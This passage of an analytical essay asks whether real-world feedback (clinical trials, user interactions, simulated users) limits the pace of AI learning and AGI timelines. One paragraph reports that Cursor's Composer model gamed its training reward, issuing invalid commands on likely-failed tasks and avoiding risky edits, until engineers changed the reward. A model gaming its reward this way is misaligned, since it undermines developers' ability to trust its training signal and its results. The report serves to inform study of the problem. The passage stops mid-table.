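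Some benefits were visible early. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed results from the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the standard double-reading group, and did 44% fewer readings.

The trial's main question was how many cancers screening had missed. These interval cancers are found after a clear mammogram, before the next screening or within two years. On the day of the mammogram, a missed cancer and a healthy breast both count as a clear result, so the researchers could tell them apart only by waiting.

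| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 12 April 2021 to 7 December 2022 | 20 months |
| Follow-up of the last women enrolled | to 7 December 2024 | 24 months |
| Analysis and publication | to January 2026 | 14 months |

AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) gives the date on which every participant had completed two years of follow-up. If the researchers had enrolled all the women in one day and published the results as soon as follow-up ended, the trial would still have taken 24 months, compared with the actual 58. More computation could not have increased that 2.4-fold speed-up.

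By the end, 82 women in the AI group had developed interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI support was not substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Calculating these percentages also required the two-year wait, because the totals include the cancers that screening missed.

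Testing the software on old mammograms would have been faster than running a trial, and researchers had already done it. Lång and colleagues cite studies that ran the same version on mammograms from women whose later health was known. The software gave its highest risk score to 45% of the mammograms taken before an interval cancer. But a trial was still needed, because old mammograms can't show what a radiologist would have done after seeing the score or whether one reader would have been enough.

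The results published in 2026 also describe software that was already in use in 2021. If developers used those results to improve the software and tested the new version the same way, they would wait at least another two years for the next results. Testing four versions, each based on the results of the last, would take at least eight years.

### Can an earlier measurement stand in for the outcome?

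Doctors often rely on surrogate endpoints, which are earlier measures that stand in for outcomes such as death. In the mammography trial, the number of cancers found at screening was available almost immediately. But finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow too slowly ever to harm them. Interval cancers are a better measure, but they take two years to count, and deaths take much longer. The University of Oxford is following women in a trial of one additional breast screening and expects little effect on deaths in the first five years. The final report on mortality is due in 2032 or 2033.

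The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats and would have seemed successful to a company that measured only heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo.

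The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in automated laboratories. Singh and colleagues added a chemical to their samples to protect the enzymes during testing, and later found that their improved phytases needed this chemical, which an animal's gut doesn't contain, to be highly active. Smith and colleagues screened mixtures in tiny wells, but protein production depends on oxygen, which is scarcer there than in larger tubes. One mixture made 0.78 grams per litre in the wells and 2.77 in tubes. Another made 0.29 in the wells and 3.04 in tubes. The measurements in wells were noisy, but a team that relied on them alone could have discarded its best mixture.

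Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that research on ageing may depend above all on reliable biomarkers, measurements that quickly show whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Without them, each test of a drug against ageing could take decades. But researchers can establish that a biomarker predicts long life only by comparing it with how long people live, in old records or new studies.

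### Predicting results and sharing trials

Sometimes a prediction can replace an experiment. Singh and colleagues wanted to see where the mutations were in the phytase, but no experimental structure was available. They used AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and avoided laboratory work that can take months. AlphaFold learned to make such predictions from the shapes of other proteins, which laboratories had spent decades measuring.

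Predictions of how well a protein works are less reliable. In Singh and colleagues' study, more than half of the first variants, chosen before the system had made any measurements, outperformed the original enzyme. In later rounds, though, the model's scores matched the measured activity only weakly, so the robots still had to test each variant. The system in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) predicts the result of an expensive measurement from a cheap one, and makes the expensive measurement only when the prediction is too uncertain.

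We have no collection of data on how people respond to new drugs that compares to the protein collection. Ruxandra Teslo calls this a feedback problem in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), because AI needs detailed data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can design much better drugs, and slow trials produce little of it.

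Researchers can also test several treatments at once. Suppose each of ten drugs needs 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 untreated patients for comparison. Ten separate trials would need 20,000 people, whereas one trial with a shared comparison group would need 11,000. If 1,000 people joined each month, recruitment would take 11 months instead of 20, but follow-up would take as long as before. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments together in 2020 and took only about three months to show that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. It was fast partly because its outcome was death within 28 days.

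### Can a century of biology fit into ten years?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These copies would plan experiments and direct laboratories as well as analyse data.

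Amodei observes that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. They include gene editing, genome sequencing and better microscopes. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on skill, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as often.

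He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. Each experiment takes time, and scientists have to run some number of them one after another to learn what they can't work out by reasoning. But he is open to the idea that AI could fit a thousand years of progress into five to ten years. The two views are consistent if extra copies of an AI mostly add separate lines of research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same distinction by comparing Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law. Workers who can't finish one job any sooner can still finish more jobs in the same time.

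The argument that AI can speed up experiments is weakest for clinical trials. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. COVID-19 vaccines worked so well that they won approval in nine months. He expects trials to take about a year per drug, and researchers to need only a few tries.

We can check the first part of this claim against the mammography trial. The researchers would have needed about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but only about 53,000 if AI had halved them. A much better treatment therefore needs a far smaller trial, but the follow-up here would still last two years.

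Teslo replies in Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that even the best drug has to be tested in bodies that need time to process it and develop side effects. Researchers must also recruit patients and satisfy regulators, and she doesn't think intelligence can easily speed up either task. Past trends support her view. According to OpenAI, DNA sequencing has improved a billionfold, but the output of new treatments hasn't kept pace, and the average length of clinical trials rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 in 2014–2018.

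In a response published by Asimov Press, a reader criticizes Teslo for judging future drugs by present ones. If every patient with a chronic disease were healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked. This is a good answer for diseases that people already have, but it is less convincing for prevention, because a drug that stops healthy people from developing Alzheimer's disease produces no visible change at first. A large benefit also doesn't reveal rare harms. To be 95% confident that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 10,000, researchers have to follow about 30,000 patients for long enough to notice the side effect, and find no cases.

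The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that drug companies will push for shorter or smaller trials as AI produces more drug candidates, and in some cases to skip the traditional trial of whether a drug works. This would save time by accepting more risk rather than by learning faster.

The record so far is too short to settle the dispute. Axios reported in July 2026 that no drug discovered by AI had won approval in the United States, but at the median pace, a drug that entered human trials in 2018 would only now be finishing them. According to Santoro (2026), 2026 is the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs have reached Phase 3, the large trials that test whether a drug works.

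Amodei's timetable looks more plausible for laboratory discoveries, where a round can take a week, than for treatments whose effects take years to appear. The earlier slot machine results give some support to his "few tries", but a new drug, unlike another slot machine, may have to be designed using what the last trial revealed. An AI learning from trials in sequence would get ten rounds in a decade if each trial took a year, but only one at the current median of 8.3 years.

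## Does learning from people have to run at human speed?

An AI that learns from people has to wait for them to read, think and reply. It may write a page of advice in seconds and then wait months to find out whether the advice helped. Cotra therefore expected very fast training to rarely involve people.

Short exchanges with people are slow one at a time, but there are a great many of them. More than a billion people use AI. If a billion of them each used it for one minute a day, that would total 60 billion seconds a day, or 60 of the 32-year lifetimes used in the lifetime anchor. But teaching someone a language, earning an employee's trust or negotiating a large contract can take months or years, and running a million such relationships in parallel doesn't make any of them shorter.

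### How live use becomes training data

To learn from its users, a developer records their sessions, works out how well the model did, updates the model and releases the new version. Few users give ratings, so the developer has to infer how satisfied they were. A programmer who keeps the model's code was probably satisfied, unlike one who deletes it or complains.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from customers' sessions. Cursor's software turns the customers' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. The new version must pass a set of tests before it replaces the old one. A cycle takes about five hours, so the 50 rounds that took four years with a 30-day wait would take just over ten days. The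 customers still work at their usual speed, but a great many of them work at once, and their feedback arrives within an hour.

In a trial comparing versions of Composer on live users, the new version's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest for so much data. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

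Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, the training system discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. They expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer jobs, although a customer's verdict on a finished job should be more informative than a reaction to one edit.

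### What can a model learn from a reply?

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. By their count, about 36% of follow-up messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, often only a hint. *WildReward* (2026) applied a stricter test to the same collection and found explicit negative feedback in 17% of follow-ups and no explicit feedback in 82%. How much a model can learn therefore depends partly on how well it interprets hints.

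Jin and colleagues had a small model rewrite unsatisfactory answers in light of the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Ten people compared its answers with those of the untrained model, and the trained model won 72.6% of the comparisons. Filtering was essential because some users gave harmful or inconsistent feedback. On the main automated test, the model improved by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. The model also learned more from conversations with 1,268 people than from the same amount of data from ten people, so a large user base adds variety as well as more data.

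*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to grade every token of a model's response using a single reply from the user. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the model acts as its own teacher, but here the teacher sees the user's reply instead of an expert's example. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely once the model sees the complaint, so training discourages them. After training on 14,000 logged conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on tests of helpfulness and following instructions. The users in those conversations had been talking to older OpenAI models, so one person's reply can teach models that the person never used.

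Developers can also give an AI system more practice from each piece of human feedback. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), the user judges one live attempt at each task. The system then makes more attempts in saved copies of the environment and grades them with a rubric based on that judgement. This saves the user's time, but the rubric may miss a fault that the user would have noticed.

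A purchase is a clearer signal than a message, but it comes later and less often. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a model on about 6,300 sessions from the Chinese retailer JD.com that had ended in a purchase. After training, the model ranked the purchased product first in 41% of test sessions, up from 27%. The researchers tested it on past sessions, not on new shoppers. A purchase also doesn't show whether the customer was still happy with the product a month later.

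### How realistic are simulated users?

Developers often use simulated users to avoid waiting for people. A language model plays a role, such as a customer who wants to return shoes, in conversation with the AI being trained. It replies in seconds, and thousands of copies can run at once. But as Jackson and colleagues put it, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between real people and simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. They used the same customer service agent throughout.

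| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

Simulated users tended to provide all the details at once and stay patient when the agent made mistakes, which made the agent's job easier. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and user ratings into a realism score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Simulators have since improved in some respects. One in *OdysSim* (2026) scored 93.2 for its reactions to the agent, close to the human score of 93.5, but reactions are only one of the six measures.

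Simulated users can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shop tasks by how often an agent had completed them with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with only 39% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers rated each task's difficulty from just five runs. Among the American participants, the average gap between simulated and real success was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on simulated users could therefore overlook problems that affect some groups more than others.

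The usefulness of an AI's medical advice can depend heavily on the person asking for it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted where real people would struggle. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but a more knowledgeable model still can't use a symptom that the person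 hasn't mentioned.

Common tests of user simulators can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work. Four existing sets of tests each caught at most six, and none detected a simulated user favouring one agent over the others. The researchers' own tests, which they had designed with such failures in mind, caught all ten.

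### Does practice with simulated users help with real ones?

A simulator can be unrealistic and still teach something useful. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was an ordinary language model told to act like a user, and another was a language model trained on what real users wrote in WildChat. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

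| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against no extra training | 50.6% |
| Trained with the WildChat model, against no extra training | 58.1% |
| Trained with the WildChat model, against trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% |

Practice with the role-playing model made no detectable difference to people, even though the assistant's score in conversations with that model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant had mostly learned to do well with that model. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but using a larger model trained on real conversations did. On a separate automated test, the WildChat simulator had the greatest advantage in open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. A realistic simulated user may therefore matter much less for tasks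 with a correct answer.

Other evidence is mixed. In *UserRL* (2025), agents that had practised with simulated users tended to do better with real ones, but the real users were five computer science PhD students. *MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 as the training partner with a simulator trained for the purpose, and the agents' average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5 with nine different models playing the user. This agrees with Suh and colleagues' result but doesn't show how people would respond. Practice can also teach habits that are unhelpful elsewhere. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), after Beam was trained with simulated customers who held back information, it began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. Extra penalties reduced the problem.

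Simulated users can therefore replace some live practice, especially when developers base them on records of real people's conversations. Those conversations took place at human speed, but developers can reuse the records as often as they like.

### Lessons that take months

Suppose an AI teaches a nine-month language course to 100,000 people at once. It gains 75,000 years of teaching experience in nine months. But if it changes its methods based on the final exam results, it has to wait another nine months to see whether the next group does better, so fifty such rounds would take more than 37 years.

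The AI may not need 50 rounds, because it could try thousands of teaching methods at once in the same course, each with a different group of pupils. As with the slot machines, about five rounds, or just under four years, might be enough to choose among a fixed set of methods, though not to develop new ones step by step. Much of the feedback in teaching also comes sooner. A tutor can see within a minute whether an explanation worked and within a week whether the pupil still remembers it, although it takes a long course to see whether pupils stay motivated.

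Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI to learn from such long-term results. They imagine a tutor that adapts to a pupil over months or years, with exam results as its reward, and a health assistant that learns from a user's sleep and resting heart rate. Real outcomes can reveal strategies that experts underrate, but the AI has to wait for those outcomes. They suggest the assistant could learn to predict how its advice will affect a user's sleep, but it would need months of real data to reliably predict slow changes.

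Simulated pupils could make the course much shorter. *StudentSim* (2026) builds a simulator of each student from that student's sparse records, so a tutor can practise without waiting for real lessons. A simulated nine-month course might take an hour. But the simulator must accurately model how fast the pupil learns, forgets and loses interest. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, warns that errors in a simulated pupil's learning speed or response to hints can distort both what the tutor learns and how well it appears to teach. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) says hardly any existing work thoroughly checks simulated students against real ones. Checking a simulated nine-month course properly would require records of real pupils over a full nine months.

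Management and negotiation are harder to speed up because much of the time passes between conversations. Employees learn to trust a manager by seeing whether the manager keeps promises when that is difficult, and a manager can't fit many such occasions into one week. In a negotiation, each side may need to consult colleagues or wait for new sales figures. If both sides let AI agents bargain for them, the agents might exchange a month's worth of offers in an afternoon. But the agents would mostly learn how to bargain with each other, and people might still want weeks to consider the result.

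### Consent, harm and people who change

Having many users doesn't guarantee much usable data, because conversations contain private information. Suh and colleagues restricted their human study to blog posts, creative writing and personal statements, partly because people who brought their own tasks might have asked for help with personal emails. Long relationships often involve even more sensitive matters, such as an illness or a dispute at work, and people other than the user may have to agree before a developer can use the records. So the experience that takes longest to gather may also be the hardest to get permission to use.

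Mistakes can also hurt people, and developers can't restore a person to a saved state. In Bean and colleagues' study, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The AI correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. These were only scenarios, but a real patient could have died. A careful developer would try a new version on a few people first, which adds rounds of testing. If a new nine-month course had to succeed with 100 pupils, then 1,000, then 10,000, it would be 27 months before everyone could use it. More copies of the AI wouldn't shorten the wait, because each stage exists to give problems time to appear.

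People also change in response to the AI. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. That would help, but other changes could make old lessons misleading. For example, pupils might stop attempting difficult exercises if their tutor always gives them the answer. Simulators can become outdated in the same way. Suh and colleagues found that the assistant trained with their WildChat simulator also did best with a second simulator, based on conversations from a different period and with different AI models. Its lessons therefore weren't limited to one group of conversations, but the result doesn't show how people would change over years with the same assistant.

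### How much is already in human records?

An AI may not need to live through most of this experience. The blog post *Reflections on Richard Sutton's Interview* points out that no single agent can live long enough to experience the whole world, so people pass on experience through language. A model can read ten years of someone's diary in seconds. Letters, biographies, court records and teachers' handbooks describe how quarrels, friendships and careers turned out, so a model can learn from those results without waiting for them. The forecasting bots showed that a model can learn a skill largely from existing text, even when each real outcome takes months to arrive.

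Silver and Sutton object that an AI trained to think like people will also inherit their mistakes. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world. The objection is strong for science but weaker for everyday social life. Ancient writers were wrong about the planets, but many of their observations about flattery, grief and ambition are still useful.

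Records are less helpful for learning how people treat an AI. Bean and colleagues' models were trained on a great deal of medical text, but people didn't give them the right information or consistently follow their correct suggestions. A developer can find many such problems in single conversations and fix them quickly. It takes much longer to learn how a child develops after ten years with a tutor that is always available and patient. Older diaries and school records can't be used to find out, because no child had such a tutor.

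## Would real-time learning delay AGI, or only slow what follows?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do whatever a capable person can do at a computer, and sometimes any job at all. Many jobs give feedback slowly, so AGI might have to wait for real-world results, just as a trainee does. But developers could first build an AI that excels at AI research, where feedback is mostly fast, and have it work out how to learn everything else quickly. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is over whether this would work.

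### Why the world might set the pace

Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, models have nearly exhausted what they can learn from people's writing, and that imitation can't produce discoveries nobody has made. They also argue that any fixed method for generating synthetic data soon stops helping as the model improves. The remaining source, in their view, is data a model generates by acting, which can improve as the model does. Their example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software.

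Silver and Sutton expect this kind of learning to carry AI well past human ability, but they also list as a safety benefit that physical experience takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however cleverly an AI designed it, and this "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement". That applies only to progress that depends on physical experience, and AlphaProof's 100 million proofs needed none. Silver and Sutton don't estimate how much of an AI's self-improvement would depend on physical experience.

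Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes much further and argues that even fully automated AI research won't quickly produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed's argument has five steps:

1. Almost every skill takes practice.
2. For most skills, AI companies don't have the data that practice would require.
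3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't supply the missing examples.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Programming is the main exception because the code online is the work itself, whereas for fundraising or diplomacy the internet mostly offers advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in AI programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and argues that most other jobs are in that position now.

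Reed objects to simulation because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and because some of the data doesn't exist until people act. Reed borrows the latter point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, arguing that customers reveal what they want by choosing, so no simulator can contain the result of a product launch before the launch. Reed admits that the second step is partly a guess.

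Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor also believe that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. In an April 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons. Developers have to wait while an agent runs into failures it can learn from, and people may not want it tested on them. Narayanan expects agents to learn many unusual cases while working inside real organisations, though he doesn't think engineers will always have to program such cases by hand. In slides for a talk, he gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

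Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and a changed society. They say that benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it, and they think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Their view of how fast AI will change society could therefore be right even if they are wrong about how fast it will develop.

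Patel took a position between these views and the rapid one. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of December 2025, he predicted a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI learn from jobs throughout the economy and pool their lessons. He expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal but the millionth might see little that the others had missed. He also found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to give machines that ability.

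### Why it might not

Byrnes gives the most direct estimate of the delay. He thinks there is more than about a 25% chance that, after someone discovers the brain's learning algorithm, training would add less than five years. Most of that training would use books, videos and virtual worlds. He expects developers to need as few as one or two full training runs, along with many smaller studies, because OpenAI seems to have needed only one full run for GPT-3. Developers could also repair a flawed run instead of starting again.

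Five years is long enough for 13 full-length runs in a row at 140 days each. It is also long enough for one run of the case Byrnes thought highly unlikely, which would take about three and a half years of uninterrupted practice in a robot body. He allowed another three to six years for engineers to turn the first crude version of the algorithm into an industrial system. The estimate counts from the discovery of the algorithm, so it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

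Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, do forecast dates. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Their main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, this is the point at which a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Estimated date |
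|---|---|
| Full model, adjusted to match the recent speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up work per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

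All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on data from one company, Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given a probability below 4% to the speed-up that the forecasters now think has happened. The trends in the table also all describe work done on computers, and none measures how long customers, patients or machines take to respond.

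Patel has since changed his mind about the date. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. His new forecast therefore depends on automated research supplying those abilities.

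### Can general ability come from fast sources?

In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the answer depends on whether practice on games, code and other simulated tasks carries over to messier real ones. Cotra suggested that it might, and Narayanan replied that strong transfer would count heavily against his speed limit.

Some learning has transferred to new tasks and settings. General models became good forecasters with little practice at forecasting, and robots that learned to walk in simulation can walk on real stairs. But training in Echoverse's simulated applications raised scores much less on live websites than in the simulations. The tasks models can handle in AI companies' real work are also much shorter than their results on standard tests would suggest.

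Reed also cites Mechanize, which says one engineer spends about a week building each of its training environments to address a single weakness in a leading model. Reed questions why developers would still have to repair weaknesses one at a time if training on some tasks brought broad ability. Automatic grading can also mislead developers. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Scores could be even more misleading in management, which is harder to grade than programming.

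But developers may pay for these repairs just because they are profitable, even if a more general method is on the way. Transfer is weak in 2026, but it could also improve later. Language models became much more general as their training text grew, and reinforcement learning has covered far fewer kinds of task so far.

The argument from Hayek is harder to answer, but it isn't enough to support Reed's conclusion. Like an AI, a founder who opens a restaurant doesn't know in advance what customers will order. An AI could match a good founder without simulating the market beforehand, as long as it learned from the first weeks of orders about as well as a person would.

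Narayanan also argued that no amount of training could make an AI reliably successful at running a company if its competitors used the same AI, because a company succeeds by doing better than its competitors and the AI would give none of them an advantage. Cotra accepted that the standard would keep rising, but replied that people who ran companies without AI advice might no longer be able to compete. An AI could outcompete those people even if half of the companies it ran went bankrupt.

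### Would a better learner need less slow experience?

Cotra offers an illustration. Perhaps ten million attempts at video games would reduce the number of long, real-world examples a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Suppose each example takes a month and 10,000 copies work at once:

| Examples needed | Serial rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000, because the copies work in shifts | 83 years |
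| 10,000 | 1 | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 50, because later lessons depend on earlier ones | 4 years 2 months |

Better general learning could therefore save decades. But once there are enough copies to gather examples in parallel, needing fewer examples saves no further time unless the learner also needs fewer successive rounds. A lawyer who has to see how one case ends before trying a new approach in the next wouldn't learn much faster with 10,000 colleagues.

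A good learner may need fewer rounds of feedback as well as fewer examples. Generalist's GEN-1 needed little robot data for each new task after learning from recordings of human work, and a language model matched a dye colour in fewer attempts than a standard statistical method. In both cases, general knowledge replaced some of the trial and error. Feedback didn't take months in either case, so it isn't clear how much general knowledge would help a manager.

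Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a learner at all, because they would need a varied set of real problems, as evolution had, to tell which of two learning algorithms is better. But anything new to the model can serve as a test, such as a game released after its training data ends or software it has never used. These tests would show whether the model learns quickly from quick feedback. They would be weaker evidence of whether it can learn from a few ambiguous results a year apart, as Reed's examples often require.

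AI companies also have some contact with the real economy already. Cursor updates its coding model from customers' reactions every few hours. Reed accepts that AI companies can learn a lot from their own use of AI in programming, and in some marketing, communications and legal work. They could also build factories and pay workers to wear cameras. Reed counts this as contact with the real economy, and it would be slow and expensive, but companies could start before their automated researchers were ready. This learning would then happen alongside the research, and would delay AGI only if it took longer than the research did.

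A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggested another way around the problem, in which an organisation of AIs notices a skill it lacks, builds practice environments and trains itself. The organisation might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with 20,000 copies collecting it, they would finish in a twentieth of the time a person would take. The reader added that the organisation couldn't learn to win wars this way, because it can't fight 1,000 of them at once.

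Narayanan's distinction between errors that do little damage and errors that do a lot adds less dramatic exceptions. He found AI research assistants more useful than shopping agents, partly because a poor report does less damage than a wrong purchase. Patients, courts and power companies won't let thousands of copies of an AI learn by making mistakes, even if each mistake would teach the copies something within minutes, so learning in such fields has to wait for permission as well as results.

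### Does AI research itself wait for the world?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance may account for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even specialists hadn't expected this much. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

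The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica puts it at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence most relevant to whether the research has to wait for anything.

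One thing it does wait for is chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Labour here includes work by both people and AIs, and research compute runs their experiments. If compute stays the same, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and a tenfold pace takes 66 times as much. If compute doubles too, doubling the labour is enough to double the pace. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that this lowers AI's share of the acceleration below half.

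If Tadepalli is right, the physical world already limits AI research, because more experiments require more chips, buildings and electricity. These needs slow the research but don't stop it. Even a lower share would mean that AI is speeding up its own development. So far, the research has not needed drug trials or year-long management experiments.

The time it takes to evaluate results may also slow the research. Automated researchers can see within hours whether a new model writes better code, but they may need a year to find out whether it is better at running a department. They could then improve models quickly at everything they can measure while learning little about the rest, the outcome Reed's essay is named after.

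A comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay shows why this matters for the date. The reader argued that if human-like continual learning is five to fifteen years away at the normal pace, automated research might deliver it in one to three. That is a fivefold speed-up, and it assumes that every part of the work gets faster. Suppose ten years of work remain:

| Part that must happen in real time | Time left after a fivefold speed-up |
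|---|---|
| None | 2 years |
| 1 year | 2.8 years |
| 5 years | 6 years |

One year of unavoidable waiting hardly changes the forecast, but five years would triple it. Nobody has measured how much waiting is unavoidable, but research on learning algorithms looks closer to the top of the table, since people developed most known algorithms on data sets, games and simulators.

### Three dates

Forecasts often disagree because they are about different events, and a limit on real-time learning affects each of them differently.

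| Event | What learning mostly waits for | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
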